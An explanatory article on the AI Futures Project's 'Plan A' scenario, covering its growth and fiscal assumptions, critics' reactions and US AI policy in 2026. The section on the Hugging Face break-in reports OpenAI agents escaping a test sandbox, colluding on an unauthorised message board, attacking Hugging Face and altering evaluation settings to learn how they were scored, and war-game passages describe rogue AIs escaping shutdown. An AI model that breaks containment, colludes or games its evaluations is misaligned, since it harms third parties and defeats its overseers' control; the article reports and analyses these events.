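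EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports a bet on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15 percent in one year by the end of 2033. The result may help settle part of the argument. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, implying a 20 percent chance. If the US economy grew as fast as the world economy does in the scenario, it would easily pass that mark in 2032.

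### Anthropic's scenarios and the public finances

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), models what happens between 2026 and 2030 as AI automates cognitive work and displaced workers look for other jobs. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent, workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

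Growth in even the extreme scenario is much slower than in Plan A's mid-2030s. In 2030, though, it is faster than the 6 percent left over for that year in the table, which makes sense because Plan A has just paused training. The Anthropic paper covers only cognitive work and stops in 2030, before Plan A's robots become important, so it neither supports nor contradicts the 200-fold figure. But it suggests that serious unemployment could arrive before there is enough new wealth to pay a large dividend.

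The timing also matters for governments. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) takes up this question. The federal government gets most of its revenue from income and payroll taxes, which fall mainly on wages. If workers' share of income fell from 60 to 45 percent, wages would shrink by a quarter relative to the economy just as more people needed help. If only 8 percent of people worked, this revenue would almost disappear. Plan A replaces it with permit fees, but a government would have to set up the permit system before it lost the tax revenue.

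### If growth is much lower

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven economic policies, including how well each would hold up in different scenarios. The citizen's dividend partly passes that test. It adjusts automatically, because companies pay little for permits when extra AIs and robots earn little. If growth were 4 to 5 percent, the dividend would be small, but most people would still have jobs.

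The dividend works worst after many workers have lost their jobs but before growth takes off. Suppose permit fees raised 2 percent of American output, or about $680 billion. Shared among 275 million adults, that is about $2,500 each, which would replace little of a laid-off accountant's salary. If the government gave the same money to 15 million displaced workers, each would get about $45,000. During this period, ordinary unemployment insurance or wage support would do more good than an equal payment to everyone.

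How well the rest of Plan A works depends on why growth is low. If AI improves slowly, the danger is further off and the capability ceiling may rarely restrict anyone. The agreement would still have drawbacks. Readers of Astral Codex Ten worried about delays to useful inventions, and one pointed out that if governments had stopped AI research ten years ago, biologists might not have AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

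One sceptic there offered to support some international limits if AI pushed annual growth above 10 percent, pushed unemployment above 20 percent, or caused security threats far worse than any so far. That is a fair test for someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology. But on the growth path in the table, annual growth doesn't pass 10 percent until 2032, three years after the agreement, so a government that waited for the growth figures would miss the date Plan A relies on.

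If Moll and Imas are right, AI could become dangerous while the economy was still growing by 5 percent a year. The case for inspections and a pause would be just as strong. The AI Futures Project's main reasons for preferring a slowdown to a long halt would also still apply, because they concern broken agreements and hidden projects rather than wealth. Alexander calls it a coincidence that the plan would also make people rich, since the rest of the team was only trying to work out what would best keep them alive. But governments would have much less money to pay citizens, host countries and foreign partners, so later presidents would have less reason to keep the agreement.

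## How the plan was received in summer 2026

Axios saw the scenario before its release and published the first news report about it on 9 July, the day it launched. It mentioned that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, but described obstacles including a gridlocked Congress, tension with China, and an administration that had only just come around to AI safety. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing, "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen."

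A columnist at Semafor wrote the next day that the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. The columnist was more impressed by the economics, and wondered whether a promise of prosperity might do more for AI safety than fear had. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion. He expected the group to annoy a lot of people with "clumsy framing" and hoped that savvier people would turn the ideas into something more compelling. The columnist also wrote that the plan pauses development for a couple of years, which matches neither the plan's six-month pause nor its five-year one.

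More than a million people read *AI 2027* in its first few weeks. No comparable figure seems to exist for Plan A, but it probably drew less attention. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that the earlier scenario had gone "mega viral", but made no similar claim about Plan A.

Plan A also competed with many other proposals. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) listed five published between 14 and 28 July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body to test models before release. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for making powerful AI widely available. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips that help China. The fifth was *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition from more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies. Its signers asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development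 if AI began to advance beyond human control.

Plan A wasn't on the list, which covered only proposals from inside the industry. It would also have been hard to place, because Axios described the dispute as between spreading powerful AI and containing it, and Plan A does some of both. It spreads research and companies around the world but holds back the most capable models.

The petition asks for much less than Plan A, because a government could build the tools and never use them. Still, Kokotajlo found it very encouraging, and he took the companies' reaction to mean "How about not plan D?" OpenAI's Sam Altman said his researchers had helped shape the petition, and he had reportedly talked to the White House about building such tools.

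He said this on 3 August in an interview for Lawfare's podcast, a week after recording his interview with 80,000 Hours. According to the Lawfare host, Kevin Frazier, the Hugging Face break-in had already led Kokotajlo to raise his estimate of Plan A's chance from 15 to 18 percent and lower Plan D's from 30 to 20 percent. These estimates are more hopeful than those of most of his co-authors. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) gives the authors' range for Plan D as 25 to 50 percent. Timewell also reports that Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

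### Who endorsed it

Much of the early praise came from people close to the project. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes thirteen people under introductions and endorsements. Three of them, Dean, Lifland and Greenblatt, wrote the plan, and a fourth, the writer Andy Masley, reviewed an early version. Buck Shlegeris, who called Plan A the best summary of the possible plans for preventing an AI catastrophe, runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist. OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who praised the transparency rules, was one of the few from a leading AI company.

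Masley's endorsement is also the most heavily qualified. He says he has no idea whether AI will progress as fast as the plan assumes, whether alignment is as difficult, or whether AI can replace human labour as easily. But he was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in the conclusions when he took these assumptions and good global governance as given. His reaction is some evidence that the plan is internally consistent, but not that its assumptions are right.

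Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right for Plan A to work. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that Plan A was the best plan available. Tyler John, who is working on verification technology, had the same first reaction but did not change his mind, and he wants "more nimble plans".

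Some arithmetic supports John's view. If a plan needs six things to go right, each with an independent 70 percent chance, it has about a 12 percent chance of working, while a plan that needs only three of them has about a 34 percent chance. But the simpler plan may achieve less, and Greenblatt argues that even a badly executed Plan A would help, which suggests that not all six steps are essential.

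Mowshowitz himself doesn't endorse the plan, but he wants people to work on it and take its details seriously. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong from 26 July, is more favorable. The reviewer expects the more controversial assumptions about AI to turn out fairly reasonable, but notices that the plan seems carefully worded to avoid saying that handing control to AIs in 2040 would be wise.

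### People who don't expect superintelligence

The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to start. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't, with each side baffled by the other's intuition. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lee but respects the objection. He writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a long way off should oppose Plan A and say so plainly, because the plan would then achieve very little in return for the sacrifices it requires.

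Larsen also thinks this is the main disagreement. In the discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he said almost every other dispute about the plan follows from whether people believe in AIs much smarter than humans. Some commenters objected that they believed in such AIs but still doubted the plan, or expected the effects to take much longer.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post who works on AI deployments made the best case that AI's economic effects will lag behind its abilities. The commenter sees a layer of "muck" between the two: liability, procurement, office politics, and unwritten knowledge. More capable models, the commenter argues, have so far needed more people to deploy them. An AI could get through the muck by itself only if intelligence could solve the problems of trust and liability. Otherwise, new companies built around AI would have to replace the old ones, which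 has historically taken decades.

Larsen has found that people who talk about bottlenecks usually expect weaker AI than he does. He pictures vast numbers of AIs thinking at 100 or 1,000 times human speed, with more knowledge and experience than any person could acquire. He finds it very hard to see how such AIs could have only small effects. One commenter had found instead that people often agree about an AI's raw abilities but disagree about what it could do with them.

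The muck seems a good reason to doubt the plan's growth figures, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt the danger, because an AI company can use its own AI for its own research without any procurement department's approval. Kokotajlo has argued that this use is already a real-world effect of AI, and probably the most important one. METR's autumn findings at Anthropic support him, though the study's caveats about what caused them still apply.

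### Government power

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, went through the plan's restrictions one by one and concluded that they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and prohibit unreasonable searches. He accepts that the plan has "anti-authoritarian intent" but calls its proposals profoundly authoritarian, and says the twentieth century offers many examples of that combination. He would rather have outside audits and a society in which companies and governments check each other.

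Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AIs plausibly inclined to do harm. He currently thinks diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion driven by software alone unlikely. Mowshowitz doubts that any evidence would satisfy him, and points out that the takeoff in Plan A also involves hardware. He also thinks Naam compares the plan with a world in which companies develop AI as fast as they can and nothing goes badly wrong. Finally, he argues that free countries have already put up with worse intrusions, such as the Covid lockdowns and the war on drugs. Those examples show that a democracy can survive controls on this scale, but they won't reassure people who think those policies did lasting damage.

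Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the horrors of the past came more often from the state than from commerce, and that the plan's inspections are designed to catch countries that break the agreement, not officials who abuse it. The AI Futures Project answers in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the president can already take over a company's work under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls. It adds that the plan's network taps and published research would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can see now.

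A commenter replied that using those powers would use up a president's political capital and that the government might lose in court. Larsen conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are today, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects them to do it badly. Krier also ridiculed the idea that the Chinese public could see what its regulators were doing and why. The group didn't address this in its reply. Publishing research could still expose a Chinese company's methods to foreign scientists, but Chinese citizens would have few ways to act on what they learned about their own officials.

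One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post expected a harsher policy than Plan A, and asked why a candidate wouldn't promise to take over the AI companies if they are as unpopular and powerful in 2028 as the scenario suggests. The reader argued that the idea is simple, has legal precedents, and would win more votes than a complicated treaty. The scenario doesn't include a takeover like this, which matters because Plan A relies on dozens of private companies to keep any one government from controlling the AIs.

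### Whether markets already reward safety

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok thinks events have destroyed any credibility the idea of a pause once had. He asks what developers could have learned about making Claude Mythos safe if they had stopped in 2023. He says alignment has improved alongside capabilities, and he expects that to continue because customers want products they can control. He opposes large sacrifices of property rights unless somebody has an extremely clear idea of the risks and the solutions.

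Larsen replied that the plan instead recommends scaling quickly to the level of top human experts and pausing only then. This summary leaves out the plan's six-month pause in 2029. Tabarrok answered that the plan's first recommendation is to buy time. They agree on more than the exchange suggests, because the AI Futures Project also thinks pausing at the level of early models such as GPT-2 would have taught researchers much less than pausing later.

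His argument about markets works best for faults that customers notice. A company that sells an unreliable coding assistant will lose business. But Hugging Face wasn't the customer when OpenAI's agents broke into its computers, and a buyer can't avoid a model with hidden goals if it behaves perfectly until it acts on them. In June Tabarrok had suggested that if nobody will pay for something, it probably isn't very important. Mowshowitz replies that this fails when there is a known reason nobody pays, such as most of the harm falling on other people.

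### Krier's case against a grand plan

Krier objects more broadly to having a big plan at all. He says governments usually write strategies that leave their options open, whereas a step-by-step scheme for the whole economy ends up looking like the worst kinds of central planning. He would rather societies muddle through by trial and error, as they always have. He also distrusts the story format, because it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and the detail can make the scenario seem more coherent than it is.

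The AI Futures Project replied that writing a coherent scenario is very difficult, and that it often had to drop ideas it liked because they contradicted something else in the story. It cited Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. It also disagreed with Krier about trial and error, saying that Plan A would allow more of it than a race, because there would be about ten years to try out ways of aligning AI instead of a few months.

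More time for experiments doesn't fully answer Krier, since regulators would also forbid some of them. But he accepts precautions for a narrow set of risks, such as engineered pandemics, where one mistake could be irreversible. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether superintelligence belongs in that set. Krier thinks it doesn't, because he doubts that superintelligence will be a single entity with drives of its own or arrive in a sudden uncontrollable leap. The authors say they expect neither, and that their scenario contains many AIs with different goals and a smooth acceleration over months or years. An acceleration over months would still leave little time to recover from a mistake.

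The reply somewhat harmed the group's reputation for openness. It accused Krier of misrepresenting the plan, and in places he had. For example, he treated the lack of a world regulator as something the group wanted to fix, and he wrote of "de facto" nationalisation although the companies stay private under the plan. But a commenter counted sixteen quotations under the heading "False Representations" and thought several were ordinary disagreements. Another found the reply so angry that they thought better of Krier after reading it. Larsen said he still found all the quotations misleading to varying degrees, but he probably wouldn't spend more time sorting them.

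### Ngo's "Selective Optimism"

Richard Ngo had worked part-time for the AI Futures Project for a year, mostly criticising drafts. The group paid him to write up his remaining objections for the launch and did not review them beforehand. His main complaint in "Selective Optimism" is that the scenario is an "optimistic forecast", which is neither a forecast nor a set of recommendations, and that readers can't tell which parts the authors want, which they merely tolerate, and which they dislike but included for realism.

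Ngo's best example is the handover to AIs in 2040. It could be the best future the authors can imagine, the best they consider realistic, or one they thought would be easy to sell. In the story, experts declare alignment a science in 2038, and people hand over control two years later. Ngo thinks most people couldn't understand such a change that quickly, let alone consent to it. He has a similar worry about the "five centuries in five years" of progress after the slowdown, which he doubts even keen accelerationists want. He fears that by treating this as the most that politics allows, the authors make slower and better outcomes look less feasible.

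Larsen responded by pointing to *Plan A Assumptions*, the supplement that separates what the AI Futures Project hopes for from what it finds realistic. The group's general rule, which treats adopting the plan as a recommendation and what follows as prediction, fails on Ngo's example. Governments choose whether to hand over power, so a reader would naturally take the 2040 date as part of the recommendation, but the group would prefer to go more slowly. Readers can learn this from the supplement, but only if they open it. The group maintains that other ways of recommending AI policy are worse because they let authors avoid making real claims about the future.

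Ngo had suggested removing every date after the agreement, since the pace from then on should depend on alignment research and on what citizens vote for. Mowshowitz thinks critics would then have mocked the scenario for having no dates. A compromise might have been to keep the dates in the text but leave 2040 out of the title, which is what people who never open the document will remember.

Ngo also objects to the story's race with China. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence, and thinks this will make their leaders cautious. He argues that assuming there will be a race could help cause one. Larsen defends the choice by saying that people in Washington already think in terms of a race. Still, this criticism seems to have changed the authors' minds more than any other that summer. By August, Kokotajlo sounded less sure. He told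 Lawfare that Ngo might be right, and that he regretted a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thought serious American regulation would probably come first and would make a deal more likely.

Finally, Ngo thinks Plan A is too confident about a sharp takeoff. He argues that someone in 2010 who saw today's AI test scores would have imagined a transformed world, with mass office layoffs or far-reaching scientific breakthroughs, and he asks why the next decade's scores should mean more than the last decade's did. Kokotajlo rejected the word "uncritically", citing his years of published forecasts, some of which had underestimated AI's effects. Scientific breakthroughs also soon began to arrive. Axios reported that on 1 August, about three weeks after Ngo's critique, OpenAI announced advances on ten major open problems in mathematics, made with an unreleased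 model. Ngo's question is still a fair one about jobs and political power.

### Buterin's triggers

Vitalik Buterin said that supporters and critics of Plan A were largely working from different assumptions about AI. Plan A assumes that superintelligence will arrive by 2040 unless people make an enormous effort to stop it. Its critics called the plan naive about human cooperation, but saw nothing naive in assuming that superintelligence would turn out well by default. Buterin said the critics' position makes total sense if AI is a normal technology and no sense if superintelligence is possible by 2030, and that he didn't know which is true.

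He therefore proposed, in comments that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that the camps agree in advance on a list of triggers. His tentative examples were super-pandemics, unemployment above 25 percent, and something involving "slaughterbots", or small autonomous weapons. If enough of these happened within a set period, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown. Both camps could accept the deal because sceptics expect the triggers not to occur and worried people expect that they will.

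Mowshowitz would love such a deal if it were credible, but he asks who would make it and why anyone would honour it. AI developers have already rushed past several things that people once considered obvious red lines.

Timing is at least as big a problem. In the extreme scenario for 2030 in Anthropic's working paper, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, which is still below Buterin's 25 percent, and the rate for the whole workforce would presumably be lower. Yet in Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal. Governments would also need one to two years to develop the inspection equipment. If they waited for a trigger before starting, it would have to occur by 2028 or early 2029 to be useful.

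A pandemic or an attack by autonomous weapons could come early enough, but people would argue about whether AI was to blame. The events of July show how that argument might go. In a discussion of Plan A, one sceptic of fast AI progress had named a clear red line: an AI agent that disobeyed its developers, broke out of its test environment, and secretly copied itself onto another system. OpenAI's agents did the first two when they broke into Hugging Face, so whether they crossed the line depends on whether they also secretly copied themselves onto another system. No government slowed AI development in response.

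Triggers inside the AI companies would give more warning than the ones that would persuade sceptics, which come late. Governments could agree, for example, to act when an outside auditor found that AI had tripled the speed of AI research. But sceptics have little reason to find that speed-up frightening, and may not agree to shut anything down because of it.

The idea could still work if the two sides agreed to build the tools for a slowdown now and argued only about when to use them. That is close to what the 1,200 employees asked for. Sceptics would be paying for equipment they expect never to need, but this is a much smaller concession than agreeing to slow down. If a slowdown were triggered late, the inspectors would at least be ready.

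## The research agenda and US policy since June 2026

On 10 July, the day after *AI 2040* came out, Larsen published a list of questions his team had left open. The AI Futures Project planned to work on some of them itself and was considering fairly large cash prizes for outsiders who made progress. The table gives the main questions, why each matters to Plan A, and the closest public work by early December.

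| Question | Why Plan A depends on it | Closest public work |
|---|---|---|
| What would rival plans look like as full scenarios? | Nobody can call Plan A the least bad plan without comparing it with others | MIRI's draft treaty for a halt, which isn't a scenario |
| How can governments obstruct covert projects, and how much would one gain from stolen or imitated models? | The slowdown has to end before a covert project finishes | Scher's 28 ways to check or support a research ban |
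| How should the US regulate AI and keep its government working? | Each country regulates its own companies | Proposals for parts of the problem |
| How can engineers convert data centres to inference-only use? | Existing AIs are supposed to keep running during the first pause | Amodo's pilot on one rack of chips |
| Can an AI audit a company without leaking its secrets? | Versions of Plan A with less published research would need this | Early commercial interest |
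| How fast would the economy grow, and how would AI companies fare? | Growth pays for the dividend, and companies have to keep investing | Anthropic's economic scenarios, which stop in 2030 |
| How persuasive may an AI be? | Voters have to make up their own minds about AI | None known |
| How should governments spend $100 trillion on defence against AI-assisted attacks? | Spreading AI widely also gives it to criminals | None known |
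| How can a permit system count robots? | The growth cap covers robots as well as chips | None known |
| Should the US and China ban AI superweapons? | A ban rewards cheating, but without one there could be an arms race | None known |
| How often do agreements like this one decline? | The authors give roughly even odds of failure or serious impairment within ten years | The group's own estimate |
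| Would China's leaders want the deal, and is there an easier version? | Nothing happens without Beijing | Dean and Larsen's plan to move compute away from research |
| How much does software progress depend on huge experiments? | Regulators can limit huge experiments more easily than small ones | Epoch AI's analysis, which leaves the question open |

Some of the smaller questions could still make a policy fail. Inspectors can compare chips by how many calculations they do per second, but robots have no common measure. If every robot needed one permit, a machine with twenty arms would need only one, like a robot that mops floors, so companies would build bigger and faster robots. Larsen would look for another way to limit growth if nobody finds a good measure.

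The $100 trillion is for protection against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, manipulation and other threats in the mid-2030s. It is most of what the world now produces in a year. If the economy grew as it does in the scenario, it would be only about 6 percent of world output in 2035, and governments could afford it.

The limit on persuasion requires distinguishing between helping people learn and convincing them that the AI is right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal may want both. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, the version of Larsen's list on the forum LessWrong, argued that the proposed tools for helping people reason either already exist and only need more users, require lobbying, or are closer to alignment research.

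Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours how a private audit might work. Chinese auditors would bring a device containing Chinese AIs to an American data centre. The AIs would look through everything the company had done there and report only whether it had broken the rules. The auditors would then destroy the device. Someone from Tinfoil, which makes verification software, wrote under Larsen's list that the company was excited to work on this.

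### A regulator that companies can't capture

Larsen wants a regulator that judges evidence well, that industry can't capture, and whose staff have good reasons to do their jobs properly. The people already in power would also have to want to create it, which conflicts with the other conditions. A president might prefer a regulator he can turn against companies he dislikes, and the leading companies might prefer one that keeps out new competitors.

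Companies may capture officials without bribing them, because officials may rely on companies for information or hope to work for them later. The amounts of money involved also make capture more likely. Larsen expects industry to put tens of trillions of dollars' worth of economic pressure on governments not to regulate. If a rule would cost AI companies $10 trillion, they could reasonably spend up to $100 billion on a lobbying campaign that would raise the chance of repeal by one percentage point. For comparison, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill that would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, $100 million a year.

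Plan A's main protection is total research transparency. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a regulator is only a few people, who might lack expertise or be open to influence. If companies published their research, outsiders could check the regulator's decisions. Some of his co-authors thought that more ordinary auditing would probably be enough, but he told 80,000 Hours that he didn't trust ordinary auditors.

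Publication can expose a captured regulator, but someone still has to replace or overrule its leaders. In the scenario, transparency comes with the agreement in 2029, so a regulator that started work earlier would lack it unless the United States required publication on its own.

OpenAI's own design for federal oversight, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, calls for independent oversight and more visibility into how AI capabilities are developing. It also reports early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. The proposals would help Plan A, but a regulator that followed a regulated company's design too closely would start out with the problem Larsen wants to avoid.

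Others would rather not create a powerful regulator yet. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours measures that would have few downsides even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless. One of its criteria is to avoid new regulatory systems that are likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) also recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while the government builds the ability to regulate well. Waiting is sensible if officials will have time to act once the danger is clear, but less so if companies fully automate AI research within about two years, as the AI Futures Project expects.

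### A government that can act under pressure

Larsen expects the public to demand regulation as forcefully as companies resist it. He thinks such an upheaval could allow some reforms that are impossible now. His examples range from easier hiring of technical experts to constitutional amendments that would restructure the government.

In one of the AI Futures Project's war games, researchers solved alignment, but the American president used the AIs to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Kokotajlo therefore wants a law that lets the government stop intelligence explosions and gives the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversight of the president's decisions.

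Both of his ideas were tentative, and both have legal problems. Federal courts decide cases brought to them, often years after the events. A congressional committee can demand documents and hold hearings, but under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can't give it a veto over the executive branch.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* avoids the second problem by using ordinary legislation. Congress would first prohibit the government from using certain kinds of AI for a list of sensitive purposes. A president who wanted an exception would have to submit a detailed proposal, including who could use the system, for what, and with what safeguards. Congress could amend the proposal before voting on it.

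If the list included domestic policing, a president would need the approval of both houses before giving the police large numbers of AI agents. But a gridlocked Congress might also block useful systems, which would tempt presidents to describe them as something else. The proposal also covers only the government's own use of AI, so it wouldn't stop a president from using an AI regulator to favour friendly companies.

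### Regulating at home first

By late July, Kokotajlo wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies before asking China to do the same. He thought this was more plausible and a better strategy.

China would have more reason to take an American offer seriously if the United States had already restricted its own AI companies than if the president met Xi while they raced ahead. Domestic rules could also start sooner than an international agreement. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, before the scenario's agreement, so a company might make a breakthrough while diplomats were still negotiating.

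The drawback of slowing American AI development is that China might catch up. Kokotajlo thinks it would catch up only a little, because much Chinese progress comes from American ideas that companies publish, leak or lose to spies, and from training on American models' answers. Slower American progress would therefore slow China too, but less so if Chinese companies make more of their own discoveries.

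Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the American lead was about six months. In the worst case, where Chinese progress didn't slow at all, China would catch up in a year if American progress slowed by half, or in two years if it slowed by a quarter. Kokotajlo would start talking to Beijing immediately and try to agree on matching rules within four weeks. Even if the talks took ten times as long, America would still have a lead when they ended.

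### Smaller steps

Kokotajlo's most ambitious interim measure would require AI companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training. He thought they were using perhaps half for research, and guessed that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. Customers might benefit from lower prices, since more compute would be available to serve them.

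His guess is roughly consistent with the group's other estimates. Going from 50 to 20 percent cuts researchers' compute by a factor of 2.5. If a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower, as the group estimates, this cut would halve the speed of progress. With the factor of three that Kokotajlo gave Lawfare, progress would slow by about 35 percent. Both factors describe an intelligence explosion, so they may not apply as well to today's research.

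The effect also depends on how fast companies add chips. If a company's total compute tripled every year, its researchers would have as much compute as before the rule after ten months, though still less than they would have had without it. Regulators would need to lower the percentage or cap total compute to keep research compute from growing. They would also have to count compute used by AI agents doing the company's own research as research compute, even though these agents run on finished models.

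Kokotajlo's other proposals are more conventional. He wants intelligence agencies to make tracking AI chips a priority and look for covert projects. He would either enforce the export controls on chips or repeal them, because smuggling could ruin a later deal. If even Beijing doesn't know where its smuggled chips are, it can't show Washington that it isn't hiding them. He also wants whistleblowers to be protected and companies to publish the rules they train their AIs to follow. He would have the government hire experts who can test models, assess safety cases and forecast where AI is heading.

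Several of these ideas have support outside his circle. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends whistleblower protections, incident reporting, better intelligence on foreign AI development, and at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Governments could adopt these measures without deciding whether to slow AI down, so they are easier to pass than the compute rule, but they wouldn't slow AI development by themselves.

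### The June orders

According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October Lawfare analysis, a June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic couldn't restore them until 1 July.

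Kokotajlo found the second order encouraging because it showed how quickly a government can change its position. The Trump administration had treated licensing as a terrible idea from the Biden years, then blocked Claude over fears that users could get around its safeguards. He had expected the leading AI company to have far more influence over the White House. He acknowledged that the government might have been gentler if OpenAI had been in the lead.

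Neither order does what Plan A requires. The executive order calls on companies to cooperate before a release, and the export-control order stopped one company's releases for 19 days. Plan A is mainly about training and research, because an intelligence explosion could happen inside a company before it released anything. The AI Futures Project also wants to limit the gap between the models company staff use and those the public can use. Blocking a release widens that gap if staff can keep using the model.

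The process was also secretive. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

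Kokotajlo had described the agents as looking for an answer key, but METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Either way, they were using unapproved means to get a better result. Cooperation among hundreds of agents is more worrying than cheating by one, because companies often rely on separate AIs to check one another.

According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, five agents also got into the company's own research computers on 19 July, ran commands, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

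The break-in was a more serious case of misalignment than anything *AI 2027* had predicted for 2026. Kokotajlo came to think Plan A was slightly more likely because of it. He complained to Lawfare that OpenAI was releasing the details bit by bit. Under total research transparency, researchers could have studied the whole incident at once.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A court could make such failures expensive, but it would be judging OpenAI's past conduct. The federal government didn't respond with any binding limit on training or on companies' internal use of AI agents.

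The AI Futures Project has seen similar delays in its roughly 100 war games. Players running the United States and China fairly often agree to shut AI down, but usually only after a superintelligent AI has escaped, when it is too late. Three or four games ended with most data centres off, a rogue AI moving from one collection of laptops to another, and at least one government still running a small covert project. Players may take more risks than real leaders would, but the real response to a smaller escape has so far been no faster.

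### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as a call for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

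The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, but faces no penalty for missing the deadline. Standards for internal controls and reviews by the boards are due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors before agreeing on the standards.

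A company that hires its own auditor can also replace one that is too strict. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect them. The accord's reported terms include nothing similar. They also don't limit research compute, require companies to publish their training methods, or make Nvidia tell the government where its chips go.

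Self-policing is hardest when a company fears its competitors. In one war game, AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align the next generation and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told the AIs to go faster.

The accord could still be a useful start. Once auditors work inside all the main American companies, they could also add up the compute used for research, as Dean and Larsen have proposed. That would help a president enforce an 80/20 rule, but Congress or the White House would have to make the audits compulsory first.

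### Congress and the candidates

No lawmaker or candidate appears to have publicly endorsed Plan A by early December, although Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee in September. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a LessWrong user asked for a bill they could urge their representatives to support, but nobody named one. One commenter suggested working for Plan S instead, because it was simpler and recent momentum seemed to favour it. Team Human, a public campaign that Hiscott and Hendrycks describe, also demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

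The Great American AI Act, the draft bill that would fund CAISI, is probably closer to Kokotajlo's smaller steps than to Plan A. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it for discussion in June. Its transparency rules are similar to those in California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Transformer called the bill the best and most serious AI safety bill yet but doubted it would get far.

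Some candidates had made AI safety an issue before Plan A existed. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, who published an unusually detailed AI agenda. At a campaign event in a county Trump had won by more than 24 points, a Presbyterian minister told McMorrow AI was among her greatest concerns.

In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader asked whether the group hoped to persuade Trump or wait for a new president. One of the plan's authors wanted to pitch it to both. He thought governments would be more willing to act once AI had larger effects on the world, but that by then it might be too late.
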